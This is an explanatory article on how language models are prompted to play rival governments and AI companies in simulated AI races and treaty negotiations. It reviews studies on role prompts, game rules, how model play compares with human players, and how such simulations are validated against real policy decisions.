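# Language models playing rival governments and leaders in AI race and treaty scenarios

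## How a language model is made to play a government

A simulated government is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots) instructed to decide or speak as a state, a leader or a state body. Researchers, armed forces and intelligence agencies use simulated governments to explore how a rival might respond to a move before anyone makes it. The practice grew out of tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based games where people play officials facing an unfolding scenario. A tabletop exercise about conflict is called a wargame. People still play out AI races and treaties this way, but a group needs an afternoon for one game, while a model can run the same game hundreds of times. It is much less clear whether people can learn anything about the real state from the model's answers.

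The test case throughout is how China responds when the United States proposes a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computing power used to train an AI system, with inspections to enforce it.

No such treaty exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, outside a monitored site. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so Beijing would be deciding whether to ban new runs of a size that a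 Chinese company had already completed.

### From predicted text to a government's answer

A language model first learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of writing, much of it English. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this forces the model to learn characters as well as facts. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for example, it needs some representation of how Obama talks and what he wants. The same should hold for a foreign ministry's press statements. Developers then train the model further on dialogues, rewarding helpful and accurate replies. Marks and colleagues propose that this second stage refines one of the characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly meet, but they are unsure how complete this account is.

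A request to play Beijing pulls the model towards a different character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, an influential early paper on the subject, compares a chatbot to an improvising actor rather than one with a script. The model holds a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, instead of settling on one in advance, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. Two runs from identical instructions can therefore portray Beijing differently, which is why careful researchers run a scenario many times. Every portrayal is based on what people have written about China or what its officials have chosen to publish, since the training text does not include the minutes of the leadership's private meetings.

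### What the role prompt already decides

The role prompt is the written instruction that tells the model whom to play, with what aims, information and limits. Here is an invented one:

> You are the government of the People's Republic of China. The year is 2027. Your aims, in order of importance, are the security of Communist Party rule, technological self-reliance, and parity with the United States in advanced AI. The United States has proposed a treaty that bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and puts foreign inspectors in large data centres. Your intelligence services believe that American companies are eight months ahead of yours. Decide whether to accept the treaty, reject it or make a counter-offer. First write your private reasoning, in under 100 words, then your public statement.

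The prompt already determines much of the answer. None of the aims mentions any danger from AI itself, so the model is unlikely to portray a China that worries about losing control of the technology. "Foreign inspectors" is a hostile phrase for people working under an agreement that, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, China would help to govern. The eight-month gap makes a freeze look as if it would lock China into second place. Governments also respond to unwelcome proposals by agreeing to talks and letting them drag on for years, or by signing and cheating, but the three options include neither.

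A simulated government's starting aims depend on which sources its briefing draws on, and the literature describes China's aims in very different ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence, and that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to win one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes the Chinese government as using every tool of the state to tilt technological competition towards its own companies, with AI as a means of shaping the world order.

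In an early test, changing the leaders' stated aims changed how often war broke out. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, open-source software for running text-based wargames with models as players. Hogan and Brennen set two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, against each other over a breakaway province and gave each leader a "dove" or "hawk" persona. They ran each pairing 20 times, for a single move covering one year. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, 4 times when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen took this as a sign of realism but warned against trusting the raw frequencies. However, under the hawk instructions, one leader was to defend sovereignty "even if it requires starting a war", and the other was to unify its people on the same terms. The results therefore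 show that the model followed its prompt, but very little about how states come to fight.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes the extreme case of this problem, in which instructions are so prescriptive that the simulation becomes a scripted demonstration. Vague instructions don't solve the problem, because the model fills the gaps from its training text. In practice, researchers can address this by publishing the prompt and running the simulation with different versions of it.

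### One turn, step by step

Most simulations place the role prompt inside a repeating sequence. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) prints the full prompts for a fourteen-day crisis among six invented nations. The simulation is about air strikes, not AI diplomacy, but the same setup would also work for a treaty.

At the start of each day, the model receives a briefing with profiles of all six nations, events so far, changes in resources and the number of days left. The program leaves out private actions that did not involve the model's own nation. The briefing for a model playing China, for example, would include the American proposal and other governments' public reactions, but not the American fallback position.

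The model next reasons in private. Drinkall limits this reasoning to fewer than 30 words. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) has models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers and asks for far more. Each model assesses the situation and its opponent, forecasts the opponent's next move, states how confident it is in the forecast, and only then decides. Over 329 turns, the models wrote some 780,000 words. This text alone does not show whether the stated reasons shape the decisions or merely accompany them, a question Payne set out to study.

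Players may also send messages. In Payne's design, each player chooses a public signal and a private action, and the two can differ. A simulated Beijing could welcome talks while telling its companies to finish their largest training runs before a cap takes effect. Each side commits to its choices for the turn before seeing the other's.

The model either chooses its action from a menu or describes it in free text. Drinkall's menu has thirty entries. Fifteen are strikes on particular targets, and one covers both sanctions and export controls (legal limits on selling goods abroad, which in AI policy apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them). A menu makes games easy to count and compare, but it limits players to the listed actions. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, accept multiple-choice tests for narrow subtasks but warn against treating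 them as a measure of overall diplomatic judgement, because real negotiators can invent new packages. Snow Globe uses free text and asks each player what action or actions it takes in response.

An adjudicator then decides what happens as a result of the moves. The adjudicator may be a person, a set of programmed rules or a second model. In Drinkall's simulation, a separate model receives the complete history, including secrets, and describes the consequences in under 250 words. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, a few seminars at the college have used language models to speed up adjudication, after earlier games with strict rules were laborious. Readers of simulation results tend to overlook the adjudicator's role. If Beijing signs the treaty and hides a data centre, the adjudicator decides whether the inspectors find it, and that ruling may affect the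 outcome more than anything the simulated government did.

Finally the program adds the consequences to the history, adjusts the resources and issues the next briefing.

Snow Globe uses only a few parts to do this. A "control" agent moderates and adjudicates, "player" agents respond in character, and a "team" collects its members' answers for a leader to merge into one. Between moves, the game keeps a history that is either shared by all sides or partial for each. A person can take the role of a player or the control. To adjudicate, the control follows an instruction to combine the players' plans into a narrative of the next month and to "Include unexpected consequences."

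One of the two case studies in the Snow Globe paper concerns AI, though at the level of a company. It uses HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which players draw a random AI incident and then a series of complications. In the sample game, a chess-playing robot has broken a seven-year-old opponent's finger. The model, playing the company's management, offers an apology, an investigation, a possible recall, new safety training, open communication and long-term research. These steps are sensible, but none requires a sacrifice the company would hesitate to make. A management worried about lawsuits might not lead with an apology. The whole game takes under a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small human group. In 2024, this showed that open-ended play had become possible, and the small model that Hogan and Brennen recommended ran on a gaming laptop. Today's models are far stronger,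 but the system's parts are much the same.

### A leader, a bureaucracy or a single state

The prompt "You are the government of China" does not address an old dispute about what a government is. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that analysts usually explain foreign policy as if the nation were one rational person choosing how to reach its goals. He described two alternatives. In one, a government's acts are the output of large organisations following their standard procedures. In the other, they result from bargaining among officials who want different things. He illustrated the difference with a chess game shown on a screen. The viewer assumes that one player with a plan is moving the pieces, but they may belong to several organisations each following its own routine, or to rivals who share control of the board.

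These views of government lead to different responses to the compute cap. If Beijing is played as a single actor, it weighs the cap against the American lead. If it is played as a group of agencies, it has to find out which agency would let inspectors into a data centre and whether the cap covers the army's computing. If officials bargain over the decision, the result may depend on which official's career is tied to domestic chips.

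Most simulations represent a government as a single decision-maker. Drinkall addresses each model as its nation's "decision authority" over both foreign and military policy. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame whose designers required one unified Russian decision each turn. Payne's players are national leaders, as are the chatbots that the CIA has built to imitate foreign presidents and prime ministers. A model playing a leader can draw on a real person's words, but the prompt leaves out the people who must carry out the leader's orders. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) instead casts the model as an experienced think-tank analyst and asks it to decide for five governments at once, so its answer is best read as an outsider's opinion about those states.

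Researchers can build some of a government's internal structure into a simulation. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated individuals, groups of equals, and leaders who decide after hearing advisers, and compared them with people in the same foreign-policy experiments. One task is relevant to the compute cap because it tested whether people rate a proposal lower when an adversary wrote it. The simulated individuals reproduced the human pattern in all three tasks of this kind, and in the group settings the effects went in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. However, the humans were experimental participants in online chatrooms, which are a poor approximation of a ministry.

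### Four meanings of "credible"

People who call a simulated government credible can mean any of four things. For the compute cap they would be:

- Experts find the answer plausible. A China specialist reads it and thinks Beijing might well reply like that.
- It matches what human players do. People playing Beijing in the same exercise make similar choices.
- It matches what the real state did. Beijing faced the decision and acted as the model had predicted.
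- It responds to changed conditions as the real state would. Make the inspections reciprocal, or raise the cap tenfold, and the simulated answer shifts when Beijing's would, in the same direction.

Plausibility is the easiest of these to test and probably the weakest. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed social simulations built on language models and found that many relied only on human judgements of "believability". They prefer an older standard, operational validity, which asks whether a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. A simulated Chinese government might be good enough for training diplomats but useless for forecasting. Expert judgements of plausibility can also be circular, because the expert and the model may have learned about China from the same books. *AI Agents Alone Are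 Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that simulations will become "persuasive narratives rather than scientific instruments". An implausible answer can also be right. The Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba puzzled American analysts, and expert reviewers might well have rejected a simulated Kremlin that made the same decision.

Agreement with human players is firmer evidence, but it is evidence that the model resembles the players, not the officials they portray. An American academic playing a Chinese official has no post to lose and no superior to fear. If the model makes the same choices as the academic, both may reflect an American idea of China. Averages can also mislead, because two samples may show a similar average effect while their members give quite different answers, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Their design keeps the criteria separate so that success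 on one does not count as success on the others.

A good record of predicting real decisions may be enough for repeated, familiar decisions, but it does not carry over to new ones. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, use the example of a barometer, which predicts the weather without containing the mechanism that produces it. Suppose a model predicts that Beijing will object to every American proposal, and Beijing does object, ten times out of ten. That perfect score does not show whether reciprocal inspections would change Beijing's mind, because the model would have predicted an objection to those too. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, add that nobody can score a prediction about an event that never happens. Most treaty proposals that a government tries out in a simulation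 will never be tried in reality.

A simulated Beijing could be too hostile in every run and still correctly show that reciprocity makes it less hostile. Zhu and colleagues found something similar on a small scale when adding biased model responses to a human sample sometimes improved the estimate of an effect. A tool that correctly ranks two versions of a clause may be useful to someone drafting a treaty, even if it is poor at predicting whether a government would accept either one.

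### Four suspected faults

Four faults could make a simulated government fail these tests.

Stereotypes come from the training text, which contains far more commentary on the Chinese government than evidence of how it deliberates. The model may therefore produce a caricature, which exaggerates what people commonly write about an actor and omits the variety within it.

Western framing means treating the institutions, concepts and aims of Western policy writing as if every state shared them. A model with this fault, playing the Chinese government, would weigh the compute cap much as a Washington think tank would, only with China and the United States swapped.

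Character drift occurs when a model moves away from its assigned role over a long exchange, often towards its usual assistant manner. A model playing Beijing might refuse inspectors on the first day and propose a balanced compromise by the tenth, even though nothing in the game explains the change.

No state has yet accepted or refused a compute cap with inspections, so the training text contains no example of that choice, and researchers have no real decision to compare with the model's.

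## Whether models follow the rules of a simulated AI race

A simulated government can pass these tests only if it follows the game it is playing. A model playing Beijing may lose track of which side is ahead and still write a fluent refusal of the compute cap, but that refusal is not evidence about China. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem before interpreting any moves. They questioned one small model about the rules of a simple AI race, then compared how seven other models and several hundred people played it. The players act as companies, as in most simulated AI races so far, so the results apply to governments only indirectly.

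### Safe or Unsafe

Two companies race over a series of rounds. In each round both choose, at the same time, between Safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Each also earns points for the round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company plays Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Company plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

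All four numbers follow from the rule that Pham and colleagues use for races with up to five companies. The companies divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and any company that plays Safe then loses 1 point for its safety work. Two Safe companies get 2 points each and end with 1. If only one plays Safe, it gets 1.6 and ends with 0.6, while its faster rival gets 2.4.

In any single round, then, Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does. The cost comes at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward there is a one in five chance after each round that it stops, which gives an average of nine. The company furthest ahead wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. Each winner then faces a possible setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is

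q = p_max × (number of Unsafe rounds ÷ total rounds)

where p_max, the maximum risk, is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 for the whole race. A company that finishes behind faces no setback and keeps its points.

The danger therefore falls only on the winner. The game leaves out the concern that an accident could harm everyone, which is one reason a government might want a compute cap.

### Nine rounds at a maximum risk of 0.60

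Suppose that the race lasts nine rounds and each company sticks to one choice throughout.

- If both play Safe, each earns 9 × 1 = 9 points plus half the prize, 59 in all, with no risk.
- If one plays Unsafe against a Safe rival, it wins by 13.5 steps to 9. It earns 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 but keeps this only 40% of the time, so it expects about 48.6.
- The Safe rival in that race earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.
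- If both play Unsafe, each earns 9 × 2 + 50 = 68 and keeps it 40% of the time, for an expected 27.2.

A company that expects restraint from its rival does better with restraint of its own, by 59 to 48.6. If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing, by 27.2 to 5.4. The break-even point is easy to find. If p is the probability that the rival plays Safe, Safe is worth 59p + 5.4(1 − p) and Unsafe is worth 48.64p + 27.2(1 − p). Safe is worth more only when p is above about 0.68. The same sums for the other two risk levels give very different games:

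| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Confidence in the rival needed for Safe to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Safe never pays |
| 0.60 | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3% |

Comparing only fixed strategies misses the incentive to play Unsafe once. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a company that does this wins by half a step and takes the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 6.7%. Its expected score is about 103 points, compared with 59 if it always plays Safe. If the rival notices and responds with one Unsafe round, the two tie and the first company's expected score is 56. Restraint is stable only when each side can detect a small breach in time to respond, which is also the purpose of inspections under a compute cap.

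Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed the two-player race for human participants and built a mathematical model of it in which players imitate whichever strategies earn more. Pham and colleagues report that, at its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe play in 99.2% of choices at the lowest risk level, 98.0% at the middle level and 1.9% at the highest. The middle figure fits the 68% threshold, because everyone would earn more if both players held back, but few are confident enough to start.

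### Reciting the rules and keeping count

For the audit, Pham and colleagues asked 41 questions in several forms to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the points for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
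| Updating that state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could recite the rules of the game almost perfectly but could not keep track of the numbers. It scored only 16.7% on questions about expected payoffs, so it probably wasn't choosing Safe because of its higher expected payoff (59 versus 48.6). Overall accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6% when the researchers supplied a verified calculation. Rewording a question changed the model's answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but the answer switched between right and wrong in only 3. Reversing the order of the answer options had no effect in the 7 pairs tested.

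Pham and colleagues did not include Qwen2.5-7B among the seven models whose play they compared with people's, and they did not ask those seven the 41 questions. A current frontier model should find the arithmetic easy, but correct recall of the rules is still poor evidence of correct play. A model playing Beijing must track more than two scores, including what the treaty permits this year and what Washington has found out. Researchers could ask the model about these things between turns and discard the runs in which it answers incorrectly.

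The same small model also behaved oddly in simpler games. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters play ten-round, two-option games under six framings, including international relations. Without messages between the players, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move in 94.4% of the rounds where it could. It alternated even in a game where one option always gives the higher payoff, so the switching cannot be a clever response to the payoffs. Letting the players exchange one non-binding sentence before each move cut switching across all four models from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised payoffs. Looking only at the games with messages might therefore have led a reader to overestimate how steady the models are as diplomats.

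### The same race in other words

Pham and colleagues next kept the rules fixed but told the race as eight different stories, replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the codes P and Q. Qwen's first-round choices stayed the same, but its later choices differed by as much as 34 percentage points from those in a plain abstract version. Six of the stories changed the model's play when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe, even though the two versions describe the same game.

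This result is little more than a warning, because the assignment of codes was tied to the order of the repetitions and the researchers could not fully separate their effects. The language model had also failed the comprehension test for this version, scoring 12.5% on updating the state. In the technology story it never played Unsafe, so it did not show the sharp change between risk levels that the mathematical model predicts.

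In another test, the researchers gave the player a card listing the immediate consequences of each possible pair of moves. The card did not add rules or reveal the rival's intentions or the length of the race. The rate of Unsafe play was 52.0% without the card and 60.8% with it, with overlapping margins of error. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up as early moves altered later ones. This buildup should be stronger in a long diplomatic game, where one odd concession on the second day appears in every later briefing.

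Giving the models a persona changed their play far more than any of this. Pham and colleagues described each company's executive as having one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The human participants had taken a standard test of risk attitude before the race, and their scores had almost no correlation with how they played (r = −0.015). People who like risk still respond to the state of the race, but the persona almost determined how several models played, much as the "hawk" instructions did for the leaders of Azuristan and Crimsonia.

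### Seven models and 340 people

The human data came from an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who recruited participants online. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish. Participants played in pairs, as companies, and nothing suggests that they had experience running a laboratory or a ministry. Both of the experiment's planned predictions failed. People played Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 0.90 as at 0.60, and their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Later exploratory analysis showed that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so, and when they were falling behind.

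Pham and colleagues compared 340 of these human records with 60 from each of the seven language models, which played against copies of themselves. The last column of the table gives the factor that best predicted a player's next choice in a statistical model, and that factor's share of the predictive weight.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Main predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
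| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk (see below) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No factor stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move (34%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk (40%) |

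GPT-5.4-nano closely matched people's average behaviour but, unlike them, hardly reacted to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted to its rival about as strongly as people did but played Unsafe less than half as often as they did. A model's reactions matter more than its average behaviour for predicting how a rival would respond to a breach of the compute cap.

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in practically every choice at the lowest risk and in practically none at high risk. Its overall rate of 33% matches racing at one of the three risk levels and holding back at the other two. In the worked example, this is also the best policy for a company whose rival is its own copy and can be expected to reason the same way. (The statistical model gave a large weight to the rival's last move, but this reflects the two copies moving together.) People, by contrast, often played Unsafe even at a risk of 0.90.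 A model that follows the rules this well may be a worse guide to how people behave than one that shares their mistakes. The same is perhaps true of governments, which have entered arms races that left both sides worse off.

A program sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, leaving about 13% unsorted, and people appeared in all eleven. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two patterns that open with mutual restraint covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with over half its races fitting no pattern. A second program, used to identify who had played a given race, recognised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 96.7% of the time and people only 33.2% of the time, because human play overlapped with that of several models.

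Some of this difference comes from the design, since sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. China also has one government, so a simulated Beijing need not vary as much as a crowd would. But a planner may take consistent results as a reason for confidence in the prediction. A model may reject the cap in 95 of 100 runs because of a narrow tendency, when the real odds of rejection are close to even.

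Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. With no persona, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 19.7% of its choices when leading and 33.1% when last, consistent with the human fear of falling behind. With the boldest personas, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63.2%) than when last (50.2%), probably because Unsafe moves are faster and companies that favour them end up in the lead. The same effect will confound any test of whether the trailing power takes more risks in a simulated US–China race, unless the positions are assigned at random.

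### A regulator among the players

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, added a regulator to the game. The user trusts an AI product or refuses it, the developer complies with safety rules or ignores them, and the regulator enforces the rules or is lenient. One model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played all three roles for one round or ten, and the players did not exchange messages. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study and on the one by Pham and colleagues, so much of the evidence on models in games about AI development comes from one circle of researchers.

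A developer gains 4 points if its product finds users and loses 0.5 by following the safety rules. If it ignores the rules, it loses 1.5 points when the regulator is strict and nothing otherwise, so complying gives it a higher score only when the rules are enforced. The regulator also gains 4 points when users adopt AI. It loses 0.5 points for enforcement in some games and 5 in others, and it earns a bonus for catching an offender. In half the set-ups, the user can choose to adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for strictness.

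GPT-4o did not always choose the option with the higher payoff. In some games, a user gained 0.8 points from trusting even an unsafe product and nothing from refusing it, so trusting was the better choice whatever the other players did. Users played by GPT-4o still tended to refuse when enforcement was expensive. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the model combined the payoffs with what it had learned from its training text about public distrust of AI. If they are right, this influence could make a simulation more realistic or merely more stereotyped, and the scores do not distinguish between the two.

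The two models behaved differently under conditional trust. When enforcement is cheap, all three players do well if everyone cooperates, and none gains by changing strategy alone. GPT-4o's players moved towards that outcome, while Mistral's settled on refusal, non-compliance and leniency, which earned them nothing. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral's became less cooperative and then recovered. In a smaller set of one-round games where the researchers assigned personalities to the players, the two models gave similar results, mostly refusal, non-compliance and leniency. Both models are now old, but an agency that had consulted only GPT-4o would have concluded that a public record of strictness builds trust in AI, while one that had consulted only Mistral would have concluded the opposite.

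### Four companies and two sets of numbers

An open-source simulation released in May 2026 is much more like the real race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete for computing power, money and influence, and each company's own model plays that company. In each one-year turn, a company can take up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor, and send short messages to the others.

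The simulation represents the United States and China only as sets of numbers, and neither government makes decisions. Each country has figures for its computing power, capital, influence and supply chain strength, and four scales from 0 to 100 for its time horizon, transparency, risk tolerance and democratic tendency. Once a year, a jury of three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) moves each country's scales by up to 5 points. The companies cannot propose or join international agreements, although the developers would like to add that option.

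The juries also had trouble with arithmetic. The developers found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as judges, poorly enforced limits on spending and computing power. Newer models solved the problem. In the race used by Pham and colleagues, an ordinary program does all the scoring, which is safer whenever a rule can be written as a formula.

The developers gave each company starting values on the same four scales. The strangest result was that DeepSeek's model consistently acted against its own values by raising its transparency and democratic tendency. The developers do not know why, but they suggest that the set-up may encourage good conduct, or that China may benefit if the Americans slow down to work on safety. Two other explanations are just as plausible. The model may have kept its usual assistant manner while playing the role, or the assigned values may have been wrong from the start,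 since the developers obtained them by asking language models and then adjusted some by hand.

The developers ran the simulation dozens of times, but more runs would not show which explanation is right. In every run, DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek, the players are truthful about their actions, and the jury rewards conduct it considers aligned. All the explanations predict the same movement under those conditions, so repeating the runs shows only that the movement is consistent. The scoring could well be the cause, because the developers found that giving more weight to the alignment score produced more honesty and restraint. Each run also lasts only three turns, which is too few to distinguish a brief show of openness from a lasting change, and the limit of 5 points a turn means that no value can move more than 15.

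Swapping which model plays which company would give better evidence of the cause. If Claude became more transparent when playing DeepSeek, the cause would probably be the role or the scoring. If DeepSeek's model became more transparent when playing Anthropic, the model would be the suspected cause. Whether a Chinese model is a better stand-in for a Chinese actor is a separate question.

### No simulated AI treaty so far

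As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study in which simulated governments negotiate an AI treaty, though several projects come close. ETHGlobal's *DeAI simulation*, built at a hackathon, brings together simulated American, Chinese and EU governments and an AI model that has just attacked their infrastructure, but it is a software demonstration, not an experiment. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), role-played actors form coalitions over AI policies. *TradeWar* (2026) covers trade negotiations between unnamed parties and states that it cannot predict real ones. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), model players choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and early war remained common in versions that allowed public messages or added a third player.

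In the closest match, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 arms-control scenarios and asked eight models to advise a named state whether to cooperate. In one scenario, Russia must decide whether to join a ban on nuclear tests. Activists want it to join, while weapons officials warn that a ban would hold back the arsenal and might favour rivals. A government deciding whether to accept a cap on compute for AI training runs would face a similar dilemma.

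The advice depended heavily on the model. GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, advised against cooperation in 72% of its answers and Google's Gemini in 69%, while Baidu's ERNIE and OpenAI's GPT favoured it in 59% and 56%. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for 65% of the prompts. Meta's Llama picked the option listed second about 65% of the time, so some of its apparent foreign policy preferences came from the order of the options. Every prompt also included a sentence giving an official's opinion, so the effect of that sentence is unknown.

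The models gave single answers as advisers, with no counterpart to bargain with. However, Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample with "None of the above" as a third option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which they could not choose in the two-option version.

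## Predictions checked against real AI policy decisions

None of the games and scenarios above has a real outcome to compare with the models' choices. A more demanding check is to give a model only what people knew before a government made a decision, and compare its prediction with what the government did. Researchers rarely do this. Larooij and Törnberg, in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the journal version of their review, classified 35 studies in which language models play interacting people or groups. Fifteen relied solely on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour looked right, and 22 used such judgements as their main check. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate the plausibility of its own output. About half of the studies compared something with outside data, but the comparison often had little bearing on the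 simulation's purpose. For example, whether posts read like real ones matters little if the simulation is meant to show how an algorithm changes behaviour on social media. One person classified all the studies, which came from a literature search in March 2025, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes methods for checking such simulations as "nascent".

One of the 35 studies, WarAgent, did simulate states. It had models replay the world wars and compared the resulting alliances and declarations of war with the historical record. The countries were disguised, but a model trained on thousands of accounts of a world war may well recognise the war anyway.

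There is even less public research on foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluate AI for statecraft. Seven use games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five cover military decision aids, wargames, escalation in simulated crises, territorial disputes and ethics in international events, and none of these five is about forecasting a government's decisions. Pozniak and Sania screened only the titles and abstracts of public work, and intelligence agencies may have run better tests in secret.

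Pozniak and Sania also explain that predictions are hard to check because governments hide what they want and sometimes deliberately misrepresent it. Transcripts of real negotiations would make the best test data, but they are also the data states are least willing to release. AI legislation is an easier place to start, because anyone can see whether a bill passed.

### What PolicyCast asks a model to predict

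PolicyCast is a dataset and set of simulations that Le, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues presented in September 2026 in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*. It contains 1,260 AI policies, including bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies, and 711 published expert analyses. The model receives a short summary of a policy and, in some tests, earlier events or profiles of the actors involved. Le and colleagues withhold evidence dated after the decision and use it only to mark the answers. The model predicts three things:

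- whether the policy passes
- which actors it materially affects
- whether it benefits or harms each of them.

Of the three predictions, only whether a policy passes concerns a government's decision. The other two concern the policy's consequences, and most of PolicyCast's results are about these consequences. Knowing that a compute cap would harm Chinese AI companies helps in predicting Beijing's response, but governments sometimes accept agreements that hurt their own companies. PolicyCast therefore tests the ability to predict consequences, which a good simulated government needs, more thoroughly than the ability to predict the government's final choice.

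The main experiments use 153 policies from 2024 or later and 34 types of actor, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs.

### F1 and macro-F1

A typical policy affects about five of the 34 actors. Suppose that a model names eight actors and four of them are correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Its recall, the share of affected actors that it found, is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. F1 combines the two:

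F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.62

Accuracy would be misleading here. The model classified 29 of the 34 actors correctly, but labeling every actor as unaffected would also get 29 right, with an F1 of zero.

Le and colleagues score predictions of benefit or harm by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "benefit" and the F1 for "harm". In the main test, always giving the more common answer would be right 64% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of 0.39, because the F1 would be 0.78 for that answer and zero for the other.

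### One analyst or a cast of actors

People who build simulations with many players hope that having a model play a chipmaker will give a more accurate picture of chipmakers than having it act as a general analyst. Le and colleagues tested this with three setups. In the first, a single prompt asked a "neutral policy analyst" to judge all the actors together. In the second, each actor had its own prompt, which told the model that it was that actor and should reason only from that actor's interests. In the third, the separate actors were also shown one another's answers and could revise their own once.

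| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is affected (F1)** | | | |
| One prompt for all actors | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Separate actors | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Separate actors, one revision | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| **Benefit or harm (macro-F1)** | | | |
| One prompt for all actors | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate actors | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate actors, one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

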